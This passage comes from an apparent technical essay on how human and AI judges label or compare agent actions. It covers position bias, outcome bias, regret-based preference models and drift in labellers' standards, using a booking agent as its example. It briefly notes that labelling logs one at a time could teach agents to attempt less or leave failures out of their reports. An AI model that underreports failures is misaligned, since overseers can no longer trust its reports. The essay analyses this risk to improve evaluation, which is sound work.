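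In Kreutzer's experiment, different people used each format. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) removed this difference in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* by having the same three professional translators judge each translation in three ways. In the first, they saw a single translation and marked every error with its type and severity. In the second, they saw two translations side by side and marked the errors in both. In the third, they saw two side by side and said only which was better, or that they were about the same. The researchers converted all the answers to "first better", "second better" or "tie" before measuring agreement.

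| Agreement between raters (alpha) | One at a time | Choosing the better of two | Marking errors in two side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and colleagues, German to English | 0.23 (0.28 standardised) | 0.24 | – |
| Song and colleagues, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Song and colleagues, English to German | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

The one clear improvement came from looking at two translations together while still judging each in detail. Choosing the better of the two added almost nothing here. Translators also became much more consistent in how they treated the two translations. For Chinese to English, when both translations contained the same error, translators marked it in both 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% of the time if they saw them together. Some of the improvement carried over to translations they had not seen side by side, where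 the figure rose to 47%.

This is useful for agents, because a labeller can look at two actions together and still give each its own good/bad label. Seeing "ask the user" next to "cancel A" might make her notice that the agent never checked for a second reservation. Applying the result to agents is an extrapolation from marking translation errors, which involves much more careful reading than giving a good/bad label. But the result suggests that some of the benefit usually attributed to comparisons comes from seeing a second item.

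The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) faced the choice of format at a larger scale. Its judges used to rank five translations of a sentence at a time, which the organisers counted as ten pairwise comparisons. In 2017 WMT made *direct assessment* its official method, in which a judge scores a single translation from 0 to 100 against a reference. *Direct Assessment* (Graham, 2016) gave practical reasons for such a move. The two methods' results correlated highly, and direct assessment seemed to need at most half the annotation time. Ranking took about 8 hours of work per translation system, while scoring 500 translations took about 2.5.

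WMT's purpose was to rank whole systems, and averaging over hundreds of sentences removes a lot of noise. It did not switch because individual scores were more reliable than individual rankings. Song and colleagues likewise got stable rankings of systems in all three of their formats, even with alphas of 0.22 to 0.36. A developer comparing the behaviour of two versions of a booking agent can also rely on averages and choose the cheaper format, but there is no such average for deciding whether a particular cancellation was a mistake.

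### A simulation of yes/no labels

*Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) studies yes/no labels directly, but with simulated raters. The example task is deciding whether an online comment is toxic. Each rater has its own weights for a comment's features and adds up the weighted features to get a perceived level of toxicity. It labels the comment toxic if this level is above its own threshold. When comparing two comments, it picks the one with the higher level, but not reliably if the two levels are very close.

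The simulation treats the average perception of the whole population as the truth. For labels, it gives each comment the answer that most of its raters chose. For comparisons, it scores each comment with the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players from wins and losses. Comparisons classified the comments more accurately under most conditions, and their lead often grew as the raters' opinions varied more. They were also more robust to careless raters.

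The researchers also examined bias, meaning the influence of a feature that should not count, such as the ethnicity of the person who posted the comment. Majority voting made this bias larger than it was in the raters' own perceptions. Comparisons were less prone to inflate it, but did not remove it. Similarly, labellers judging an agent might be slightly too lenient towards polite messages. If most of them are just lenient enough to call a borderline cancellation good, the majority label will not show the doubts of the rest.

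Part of this advantage comes from the model's design, in which raters who compare have no threshold to disagree about. Real people might also pay attention to different things when they compare. The simulation supports using comparisons to put actions in order, but not to find the zero point, because somebody still has to decide where on the ranking "toxic" begins.

### When a rating and a comparison conflict

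The best-known figures on agreement between formats come from Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*. They collected ratings from 1 to 7 for single chatbot responses, and separately collected comparisons of the same responses in pairs. They then checked whether the response with the higher rating was also the one that won the comparison. The formats disagreed in 59.4% of 500 cases for human labellers and in 58% of 42,000 cases for the AI judge GPT-3.5-Turbo. (The paper's introduction has these two figures the other way round.)

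Most of the disagreements involve a tie in one format and a winner in the other, so these numbers don't mean that people reverse their preferences more often than not.

| | Human labellers | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

A tie in the ratings hardly contradicts a narrow win in the comparison, since two responses can both deserve a 6 while one is slightly better. Only the last row shows real reversals, where the two formats named different winners. These are still common. Among pairs for which both formats named a winner, the winners differed 34% of the time for people and 38% for the AI judge, where random answers would give 50%. Reversals tend to be close calls, with the two responses rated closer together on average than when the formats agreed.

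The human figure of 59.4% also includes disagreement between people as well as between formats, because 13 people gave the ratings and 13 different people made the comparisons. Bansal and colleagues measured how often one person's comparison matched the combined verdict of three others, counting half a point when only one side said "equal". The agreement was 62.7%. Scored the same way, the two formats agree in about 63% of cases. Combined answers from several people should be steadier than one person's, so the format probably had some effect, but ordinary disagreement between people could account for much of the 59.4%.

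Even two ways of collecting ratings gave conflicting results. In 58% of 500 cases, the researchers got a different order when they asked for ratings of both responses at once than when they collected the ratings separately. A disagreement rate near 60% between rating and choosing may therefore reflect how unstable close judgements are under any change of procedure, as well as a difference between the two formats.

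With good/bad labels, ties would be even more common. About 80% of the ratings in this study were above the midpoint of the scale. If labellers had called those responses good and the rest bad, at least two-thirds of pairs would have had identical labels, assuming paired responses differed no more than randomly chosen ones. A developer who counted these ties as conflicts would conclude that labels and comparisons disagree most of the time, even if no labeller had contradicted themselves. The useful count for labels is how often a labeller prefers an action they called bad to one they called good.

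Bansal and colleagues also found that models do better when they are tested in the same format they were trained on. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. They then used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, and measured how often the chosen response beat a stronger model's.

| Gain in win rate over unselected responses | Picked by the ratings-trained reward model | Picked by the comparison-trained reward model |
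|---|---|---|
| People judged by comparing | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| People judged by rating | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

Only the first row shows a clear advantage for agents tested in the format they were trained on. In the second, the lead is 0.7 points, too small to mean much. A developer who saw only the first row could have concluded that comparisons are twice as effective for training, while one who saw only the second could have concluded that the format makes no difference. Someone who trains a booking agent on good/bad labels and tests it only by comparing transcripts may underestimate how much the labels helped. Testing the agent in both formats would reveal the discrepancy.

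### How AI judges score and compare

Newer AI judges show the same pattern, with somewhat lower conflict rates. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, asked AI judges to score responses from 1 to 5 and to compare them in pairs. The two formats conflicted in 23% of pairs for Llama 3.1 70B, 28% for GPT-4o and 37% for the small Llama 3.2 3B. Like Bansal and colleagues, they counted a tie in only one format as a conflict.

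Finer scales reduced the conflicts because fewer responses got the same score. The researchers also replaced the judge's single most likely score with an average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. With both changes, conflicts fell to 15% for Llama 3.1 70B and 23% for GPT-4o. A good/bad label is the coarsest scale possible, but an AI judge also assigns a probability to the word "good", and a developer who records that probability can tell a confident "good" from a doubtful one.

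Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that the average of a judge's possible answers, weighted by their probability, was more accurate than its most likely answer in 92 of 120 tests. On a scale from 1 to 9, the most likely scores for the two responses tied in 17% of GPT-4o's pairs and 35% of Llama 3.1 8B's. The best format also depended on the judge. On a set of pairs with known winners, GPT-4o was right 90.5% of the time when it chose between two responses and 88.0% when it scored them separately. Llama 3.1 8B did better with separate scores, at 79.3% against 74.2%. The researchers suggest that comparing responses takes a stronger model because the model has to use more text at once.

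*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 AI judges on 650 questions, each with six answers. In an easy set, the answers came from six models of very different ability, and in a hard set, they all came from the same model. The judges compared every pair of answers in both orders.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro, easy | Gemini 2.5 Pro, hard | GPT-5-Chat, easy | GPT-5-Chat, hard |
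|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different verdict when the order changed | 7% | 25% | 14% | 44% |
| Scores and comparisons agreed | 69% | 33% | 78% | 42% |

GPT-5-Chat gave contradictory judgments about twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro when the order of the options changed, but its scores matched its comparisons more often. We can therefore infer little about a judge's other kinds of consistency from testing one. Stronger models have since replaced both of these 2025 models, so the percentages are probably out of date.

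The same study also had people make comparisons, with the two orders of each pair shown to different people so that nobody could remember an earlier answer. Their verdicts conflicted in 15% of easy pairs and 33% of hard ones. These figures measure how often different people disagreed, so they aren't directly comparable to the AI judges' figures.

### Position bias

A judge with *position bias* favours an answer because of where it appears, for example because it comes first. The standard precaution is to ask for each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and to record a tie if the verdict changes. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdict changed in 47% of pairs. Its instructions did not allow it to answer "equal", so all of its ties came from these changes.

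Position bias can favour the first option in one task and the second in another. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six small AI judges compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality. When GPT-5.4 mini changed its verdict on two school texts, it had picked the text shown first 97% of the time. With essays, it did so 3% of the time. A developer therefore can't measure the bias on one task and apply the same correction to every task. If a pipeline always showed the agent's actual action first and a constructed alternative second, this bias would systematically favour or penalise the actual action.

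Brocai and Becker also argue that raw rates of inconsistency make judges look worse than they are. Under the Bradley–Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-probability of the data by exactly the difference in value between the two items. If the items are nearly equal, the verdict is almost random, and reversing it does little harm to the final ranking. A reversal between two very different items is strong evidence that the judge has made a mistake.

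The judges behaved much as this predicts. GPT-5.4 mini kept its verdict in 66% of the closest quarter of school text pairs and in 96% of the most distant quarter. Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict in only 22% of all pairs, but its ranking of the texts matched the human ranking almost as well as GPT-5.4 nano's did, and GPT-5.4 nano kept its verdict in 78%. Across the six judges and two sets of texts, a judge's consistency on distant pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with how well its ranking matched the human one. For overall consistency, the correlation was 0.56, which was not statistically significant, but 12 data points are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

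Good/bad labels avoid this position bias because the labeller sees only one action. The argument about difficulty still applies, with distance from the threshold replacing the difference between two items. If an AI judge inconsistently labels an action worth almost zero, it does little harm, since acting and holding back are about equally good for the user, but calling a cancellation worth −10 "good" does a lot of harm, even if it happens rarely. An overall agreement rate counts both mistakes equally, so a developer should check separately how the judge labels clearly disastrous actions.

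### Preference cycles

Comparisons can also be inconsistent as a group. If a judge prefers asking over cancelling A, cancelling A over cancelling B, and cancelling B over asking, its preferences form a *cycle*, and no ranking fits them. A Bradley–Terry model gives every option a single value, so it can't represent a cycle and treats at least one of the three answers as noise.

Strict cycles seem to be rare in AI judges. Wang and colleagues found contradictions in 12% of sets of four responses for GPT-4o and 32% for Llama 3.2 3B, but they counted ties too, and ties caused most of the contradictions. Typically, a judge finds A equal to B and B equal to C, but prefers A to C. This can be reasonable, because a judge that can't detect a difference of 1 will answer this way when A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. In Brocai and Becker's experiment, such patterns appeared in 4 to 29% of triples, and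 strict cycles in 0.0% for every judge.

The results of Feng and colleagues lead to the same conclusion. They counted how many of a judge's 30 answers on a question (15 pairs in two orders) would have to change before all of them fitted one ranking. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard set, the average was 4.1. Its verdicts on 25% of the pairs conflicted when the order changed. Each of those pairs needs at least one change, so they account for at least 3.75 of the 4.1, and all other contradictions added only about 0.3. Having the judge write down its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair cut the order conflicts by 16%.

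Cycles can also be used to measure how well a labeller agrees with herself. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposes collecting comparisons in triples and counting how many triples fit a ranking. If labellers may declare ties, 13 of the 27 possible sets of answers fit a ranking, so somebody answering at random would pass 48% of the time. A labeller who passes 90% of the time would score (0.90 − 0.48)/(1 − 0.48), or about 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nobody has to judge anything twice, which saves money and avoids testing people when they are tired. But the test would miss a labeller who always prefers the shortest log, since that rule never produces a cycle.

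The test for cycles can't be used for good/bad labels, because any set of labels is compatible with some threshold, so even a careless labeller never produces a cycle. The only direct way to find out how well she agrees with herself is to show her some of the same actions again. This is possible with irreversible actions because the agent's log remains even when, for example, a reservation is gone. She should see only what she saw the first time, since otherwise she might change a label just because she has learned how things turned out.

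## Why judging one action and choosing between two can give opposite answers

Most of the conflicts between ratings and comparisons in the previous section were ties or close calls, and more careful labellers might avoid some of them. Psychologists have also found conflicts that have little to do with carelessness. When each person sees only one of two options, those who see X value it more than those who see Y value Y, but people who see both options value Y more.

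In *separate evaluation*, people judge one option by itself, while in *joint evaluation* they judge options side by side. A labeller who reads a single log and marks the agent's cancellation "good" is using separate evaluation. A pairwise comparison is always joint.

### A number without a scale

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 202 students how much they would pay for a CD changer. One model held 5 discs and had a total harmonic distortion of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01%. Hsee told all the students that less distortion means better sound, and told some that distortion ranges from 0.002% to 0.012% in most models on the market. Some students priced both models side by side, while others saw and priced only one. A later review by Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*,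 gives the average prices.

| | 5 discs, 0.003% distortion | 20 discs, 0.01% distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Seen together | $228 | $204 |
| Seen alone | $212 | $256 |
| Seen together, range given | $222 | $186 |
| Seen alone, range given | $222 | $177 |

Students who saw only the 20-disc model and didn't know the range of distortion on the market couldn't tell whether 0.01% was good or bad, so the price they offered depended mostly on capacity. Students who saw both models could see that the other one had less than a third of the distortion. Students who knew the range could tell that 0.01% was close to the worst, and they offered much less for the 20-disc model even when they saw it alone.

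Hsee's *evaluability hypothesis* generalises this. An attribute that is hard to judge by itself has little influence in separate evaluation and more in joint evaluation, because the other option provides a point of comparison. If one option is better on the hard attribute and the other is better on an easy one, the preference order can reverse between separate and joint evaluation.

The students named a price in every condition, so the reversal came from what they saw, not from a change in the question. Labelling one action good or bad is a different task from choosing between two, and that difference can cause reversals too. For example, people often choose a bet with a likely small win over one with an unlikely large win, but demand a higher price to sell the second bet. A developer can separate the two effects by showing a labeller two actions together and asking for a good/bad label on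 each. This is joint evaluation with absolute labels, much as the translators did when they marked errors in two translations side by side.

*Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998) removed any real trade-off between the options. Students priced dinnerware in a clearance sale. One set had 24 intact pieces. The other had the same 24 pieces plus 8 cups, 2 of them broken, and 8 saucers, 7 of them broken, so 31 of its 40 pieces were intact.

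| | 24 pieces, all intact | 40 pieces, 31 intact |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | $32.69 | $23.25 |
| Seen together | $29.70 | $32.03 |

Few students would know whether 31 pieces is a lot, but anybody can tell that broken saucers are bad. Hsee points out that the students who saw one set didn't knowingly prefer the worse option, since they were unaware of the other set. A labeller who reads only one log also judges it without knowing the alternative.

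The review's most useful experiment for understanding good/bad labels is about exam scores. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate an applicant's potential from 0 to 10, given her score on an unfamiliar exam. Each student saw one score.

| What the students knew about the exam | Score 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| The average was 1,250 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
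| Scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

Students who knew only the exam's average score separated scores above it from scores below it, but hardly distinguished between two scores on the same side. A good/bad label gives roughly the same information. Students who knew nothing about the exam could not even tell which scores were above average. Labellers therefore need to know the threshold between acceptable and unacceptable for each feature they judge, such as how much access a cancellation normally requires.

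### Which features of a log need a contrast

Nobody in these experiments judged an agent, so applying them to agents is an inference from studies of shoppers and students.

Hsee and colleagues note that yes/no attributes are often easy to judge alone, because people know both possible values. One such attribute is whether the agent finished the task. It is harder to judge whether the agent took an unnecessary risk, because that depends on other ways of doing the task, which the log may not include.

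| Feature of the agent's run | Judged alone | Judged beside an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| It finished the task | Easy | Easy |
| Its report is polite and confident | Easy | Easy |
| It broke an explicit rule | Easy for a labeller who knows the rule | Easy for a labeller who knows the rule |
| A safer route existed | Hard | Easy if the alternative took that route |
| It used a permission it didn't need | Hard | Easy if the alternative managed without it |
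| It changed 40 records | Hard without knowing what is usual | Easier |

In one run, the booking agent logs in with full access to the user's account, cancels reservation A and reports "Done, your trip is cancelled." In another, it searches with read-only access, finds both reservations and asks which one to cancel. A labeller who sees only the first run might well label it "good", because the task is finished and the report is clear. She might well label the second run "bad" if she sees it alone, because the task is unfinished and the agent has only asked a question. But if she sees both runs, she can tell that there were two reservations to choose between and that the agent could have found this out without full access, so she might well prefer the second.

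The dinnerware result suggests that an agent that attempts only 24 steps and completes them all may get better labels than one that completes the same 24 and 7 more, but openly reports failing at another 9. Labelling one log at a time could then teach agents to attempt less or to leave failures out of their reports. The analogy is imperfect because a buyer can throw away a broken saucer, while a failed irreversible step may have done lasting harm. In that case the labeller would be right to give the longer run a worse label.

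Reversals are probably weaker among experienced labellers. Hsee and colleagues point out that people who judge options one after another remember the earlier ones, so their judgements are partly joint. A labeller who has read 500 booking logs has a good idea of how much access agents normally use. But her standard then depends on how those agents behaved, which causes problems when their behaviour changes.

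Less experienced labellers could get some of this knowledge from a note, just as the students learned the range of distortion. They might read, for example, that read-only access is enough to search for reservations and that the agent can ask the user a question at any point. Writing a note takes much less work than constructing a full alternative for every log, though nobody in these studies tested this approach on agents.

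### Why side by side is not always better

Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues that neither method is reliable in general, even though joint evaluation gives people more information. People may ignore something important in separate evaluation because they can't judge it, and may give too much weight to a difference in joint evaluation just because it is easy to see. The students in the CD experiment couldn't know whether they would hear the difference between 0.003% and 0.01% distortion. If they wouldn't, the students who saw only one model and paid for capacity judged more accurately.

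The same could happen with agents. If one run took four seconds and another took nine, a labeller judging them separately would hardly notice, but the difference might decide a comparison between two otherwise similar runs. Sunstein, quoted in Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018), a blog post about the article, adds that sellers can exploit both ways of judging by choosing which features buyers can compare. A developer who constructs an alternative for the labeller makes the same kind of choice. For example, cancelling reservation A without asking looks cautious next to a run that cancels both reservations.

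Comparisons can also weaken a rule that people apply firmly when they judge options one at a time. In an experiment that Hsee and colleagues describe, one candidate would create 5,000 jobs but had a misdemeanour conviction, and the other would create 1,000 jobs and had a clean record. People rated the candidate with the clean record higher when they saw the candidates separately, but voted for the other one when they saw both. A labeller might similarly reject a cancellation because it lacked the required approval, yet prefer it in a comparison because it saved the user $400. Single labels may therefore be safer for rules that an agent should never break.

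Sunstein concludes that the right method depends on the goal. Hsee's dinnerware paper gives a reason to trust separate evaluation when the goal is a satisfied customer, because people normally use a product without the rejected one next to it. The user of a booking agent also experiences only one course of events. But an agent can do harm that the user never notices. Logging in with full access, for example, exposes the account to more damage if something goes wrong, even if nobody compares it with a safer login. Joint evaluation seems better for such hidden risks, provided the agent could really have taken the alternative.

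### When the labeller knows the result

After an irreversible action, the labeller often knows the result, and a result is very easy to judge without comparing it to another. People show *outcome bias* when the result changes their opinion of a decision even though they already know everything the decision-maker knew.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, had 20 students rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), and reminded them to judge the quality of the thinking. In one case, a bypass operation would relieve a man's chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The physician's decision to operate received an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven such pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 higher after a good result than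 after a bad one. Students gave both versions the same rating 46% of the time, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online and showed each of them only one result. The good result raised ratings by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. The two studies calculated these figures differently, so part of the gap may come from the method. But labelling an irreversible action is more like the replication, since the labeller sees only one result. Even among participants who said that the result should not count, the effect was 0.64 standard deviations, although with a wide margin of error (0.21 to 1.08).

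The effect on an agent's labels is clearest with the earlier rewards, where a right cancellation is worth 1, a wrong one −9, and asking 0. A reckless agent cancels reservation A when A and B are equally likely to be the right one to cancel. A careful agent has checked the dates against the user's messages and is 98% sure of its choice.

| | Reckless agent | Careful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of cancelling the right reservation | 50% | 98% |
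| Average value of cancelling | −4 | 0.8 |
| "Good" labels if the labeller judges the result | 50% | 98% |
| "Good" labels if the labeller judges the decision | 0% | 100% |

A labeller who judges results therefore calls a lucky reckless cancellation "good" and an unlucky careful one "bad". Over many runs, the careful agent still gets more "good" labels. However, the labels don't record that a wrong cancellation loses nine times as much as a right one gains. An agent that learned to cancel whenever "good" was the more likely label would do so at anything above 50% certainty, when with these rewards it should be at least 90% sure.

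Labellers should sometimes see results. Baron and Hershey point out that a result is fair evidence when the judge doesn't know everything the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a reason to hide something. This may be why waiting for the outcome helped in the shopping experiment of Liang and colleagues, where the outcome could expose misleading advice. In the bypass case, the students already had all the facts, so the result reflected only luck. A result should therefore change a label if it reveals something the agent knew or could have found out, such as a second reservation, but not if it only reveals which of two known possibilities happened.

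The bias persists when people choose between two actions. In Baron and Hershey's experiments with monetary gambles, people rated a decision more highly when the option not chosen turned out badly than when it turned out well. If a developer simulates asking the user, and the simulated user doesn't reply, the reckless cancellation will look wiser than it was.

A developer can measure outcome bias by giving two groups of labellers the same log, with a good result attached for one group and a bad result for the other. If the log contains everything the agent knew, any difference between the groups' labels beyond ordinary noise is outcome bias.

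### Summed reward and regret

Labellers may thus be reporting either how well things went or how well the agent chose. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, expresses each possibility as a formula for comparing trajectories.

The usual assumption, which Christiano and colleagues also made, is that people compare the total reward in each trajectory:

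P(1 over 2) = σ(reward₁ − reward₂)

Knox and colleagues propose that people compare *regret*, which measures how far each choice fell short of the best one available. For action a in situation s,

regret(s, a) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

Here Q\*(s, a) is the average total reward from taking action a and then acting as well as possible, and V\*(s) is the same average for the best action available. The regret of a trajectory is the sum over its actions. People tend to prefer the trajectory with less regret:

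P(1 over 2) = σ(regret₂ − regret₁)

The two models can give opposite answers when luck affects the outcome. Suppose a labeller compares each agent's cancellation with asking the user in the same situation.

| | Reckless cancellation, lucky result | Careful cancellation, unlucky result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward received | 1 | −9 |
| Regret of cancelling | 4 | 0 |
| Regret of asking | 0 | 0.8 |
| Preferred to asking, summed-reward model | 73% | 0.01% |
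| Preferred to asking, regret model | 2% | 69% |

Knox and colleagues give the example of a lottery ticket, which can be a bad buy even if it wins. They also show that the models make different predictions about trajectories that stop too early. A car speeding towards a wall has lost nothing yet, while a car that has just escaped a crash with a scrape has lost a little, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will prefer the first. An agent's log has the same problem if it ends right after an irreversible cancellation, before the traveller has missed anything.

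Regret-based comparisons can also contain information that summed-reward comparisons lack. Suppose a safe option is worth 0, and a risky one has equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. The risk is worth taking only if the win is worth more than 10. Somebody who compares results without error will prefer winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, whether the win is worth 9 or 11, so their answers don't show whether to take the risk. Somebody who compares regret will prefer the safe option if the win is worth 9 and the risky option if it is worth 11. The problem with comparing results should be less severe in practice, because people make errors, and how often they make them gives some indication of the size of a difference.

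Using regret doesn't restore the missing zero point if the labeller compares only cancelling A with cancelling B. The best available action is the same for both, so its value, V\*, drops out of the comparison. Knox and colleagues prove that regret-based comparisons are enough to find the best policies, but their proof assumes unlimited comparisons of every possible pair, which would include pairs in which the agent asks.

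Although that work covers only comparisons, the idea of regret also gives good/bad labels a clear meaning. "Good" could mean that an action has no regret, because the agent had nothing better available. Since an agent can nearly always stop or ask, such an action is worth at least as much as stopping, so the label would show whether the agent should have acted.

### The evidence for regret, and what it demands of a labeller

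Knox and colleagues tested the models on 1,812 comparisons from 50 people, who watched a delivery van move around a grid and knew the reward or penalty for each move. The regret model predicted their choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. The improvement was small: the regret model typically gave the choice people made a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the summed-reward model. The regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when there were few comparisons, though both models did well with many.

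The experiment is good evidence that people care where a trajectory starts and where it leaves the van, as well as what it earns on the way. Because the van's moves always had the same effect, the experiment can't show whether people forgive a decision that turns out badly through bad luck. The outcome-bias experiments suggest that they often don't. Labels and comparisons for real agents probably reflect both the decision and its result, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

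The difference matters when a developer interprets a reward model's scores. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people compare regret but the developer assumes they compare summed reward, the learned scores approximate negative regret. If the scores were exact, the best action in every situation would score 0, and choosing the highest score would still be right. But a score of 0 would mean that no better action was available, not that the action was worth nothing to the user. Because learned scores contain errors, using them as rewards can also change which policy looks best.

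To judge regret, a labeller has to know which options the agent had, how likely each result was, and how good or bad each would be for the user. The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is less plausible when they have little expertise. The labeller also has to judge from what the agent could see, which is difficult if she knows about a reservation that the search tool hid. The formulas of Knox and colleagues do not address this problem because they treat the situation as fully known.

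These demands largely concern features that are hard to judge without a comparison, such as whether a safer route existed. A labeller who sees one log and no alternatives may want to judge the decision but have little evidence beyond the finished task, the report and the result.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can learn to judge by a chosen standard. Showing people each trajectory's regret or summed reward made their choices follow that quantity more closely, but a developer who can calculate those figures has little need for labellers. Teaching people to work out the quantity themselves, with an example and some practice, also worked when they then judged the same task. Rewording the question alone helped only for some standards in some settings.

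Training in summed reward carried over to a new task, but training in regret did not. People in the regret group reported more trouble concentrating and following the method, and the researchers suspect that learning the method and then a new task tired them out. For a booking agent, it would probably be better to train labellers on booking logs than on a general exercise, and to list the options the agent had so labellers don't have to work them out for every log.

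## How a labeller's standard of "good" shifts over time

Teaching labellers to judge by a chosen standard helps only for as long as they keep to it. A labeller's threshold τ can move, so that the same action gets a different label in June than it got in January. This is called *calibration drift*. In the logistic model, it means giving the threshold a date:

P(good at time t) = σ(u − τ_t)

If a labeller's threshold τ rises from 0 to 2, the probability that she calls an action worth 1 "good" falls from 73% to 27%. The change doesn't affect her comparisons within one session, because the probability that she prefers A to B, σ(u_A − u_B), doesn't depend on τ.

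An agent can improve and still receive a smaller share of "good" labels if the labellers' standard rises. Suppose a developer improves an agent so that its typical action is worth 2 instead of 1, while the labellers' threshold rises from 0 to 2. The share of "good" labels falls from 73% to 50%, and a reward model trained on both batches would learn to score the old behaviour higher.

Converting old labels into comparisons doesn't remove the drift. Suppose A and B are both worth 1, but the labeller judged A when her threshold for "good" was 0 and B when it was 2. When the labels differ, A is the "good" one 88% of the time, exactly as if A were worth 2 more than B. A comparison avoids drift only if someone judges both actions at the same time.

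### Votes on models that never changed

The best direct evidence of drift comes from votes on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Voters there can choose the better of two answers, which is a comparison, or vote that both are bad, which is an absolute judgement. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions were fixed.

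The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that voters saw often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But voters' opinions of which model was better stayed the same in 2024, when most of the votes were cast. The stronger model's share of the votes with a winner had no trend that year.

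In the logistic model, a rise from 15.5% to 23.3% corresponds to a threshold about 0.5 higher. That would cut the chance that an action worth 1 is labelled "good" from 73% to 62%. These votes are about chatbot answers, so the standard could drift at quite a different speed for agents.

Individual voters became stricter over time. Among voters seen over at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month, and it also rose when the same voter judged the same pair again. The data identify voters by network address, so some "voters" may be several people. The later new voters arrived, the stricter they were from their first recorded vote, so a developer can't restore the old standard just by hiring new labellers.

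Chen and colleagues think people got used to better AI. The average model on the site in August 2024 had an expected score of 78% against the average model of May 2023, yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% in the first month and 20.6% in the last. The standard seems to have risen about as fast as the models improved. Harder prompts could explain some of the rise in the standard, but the rise remained after controlling for difficulty, language and topic. The data contained no prompt text, so these controls may have missed some differences between prompts.

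A much smaller study suggests that a single careful reader's standard can also shift. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label the function of each, then repeat the task months later. The second time, the expert divided the text in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The two sets of labels followed much the same order but were offset by one step, as if the borders between the categories had moved.

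### What comparisons do not escape

Comparisons do change if a labeller starts to care about different features. Suppose one run of the booking agent is fast but uses full access, and another is slower but uses read-only access. The labeller values the slower run at 1 and the faster one at 3 − 2w, where w is how much she worries about access. If w is 0.5, the faster run is worth 2 and she prefers it 73% of the time. If a news story about a stolen password raises w to 1.5, the faster run is worth 0 and she prefers it 27% of the time.

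Tiredness also affects both formats, because it adds noise. If the noise doubles, the chance that a labeller picks an action that is better by 4 falls from 98% to 88%. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) tracks the accuracy of people who each labelled 200 images in one session. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse. Another got worse in the second half and partly recovered, but passed 8 of 10 attention checks, which was enough to count as reliable. These people were chosen because their accuracy changed in distinct ways, so their results don't show how common such changes are.

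A developer can tell tiredness from a rising threshold by looking at comparisons with a clear winner, because tired labellers get more of these wrong and stricter labellers don't. In the 2024 LMArena votes, the stronger model's share didn't move towards 50%, as it would have if voters had become tired or careless.

### The agent's own record

A labeller may also judge an agent against its usual behaviour. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each step, people set a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats), with 0 for doing nothing.

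The researchers told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest safe route. The dog behaved as described for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the detour, and the researchers looked at the feedback on its first step.

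| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback on the detour | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
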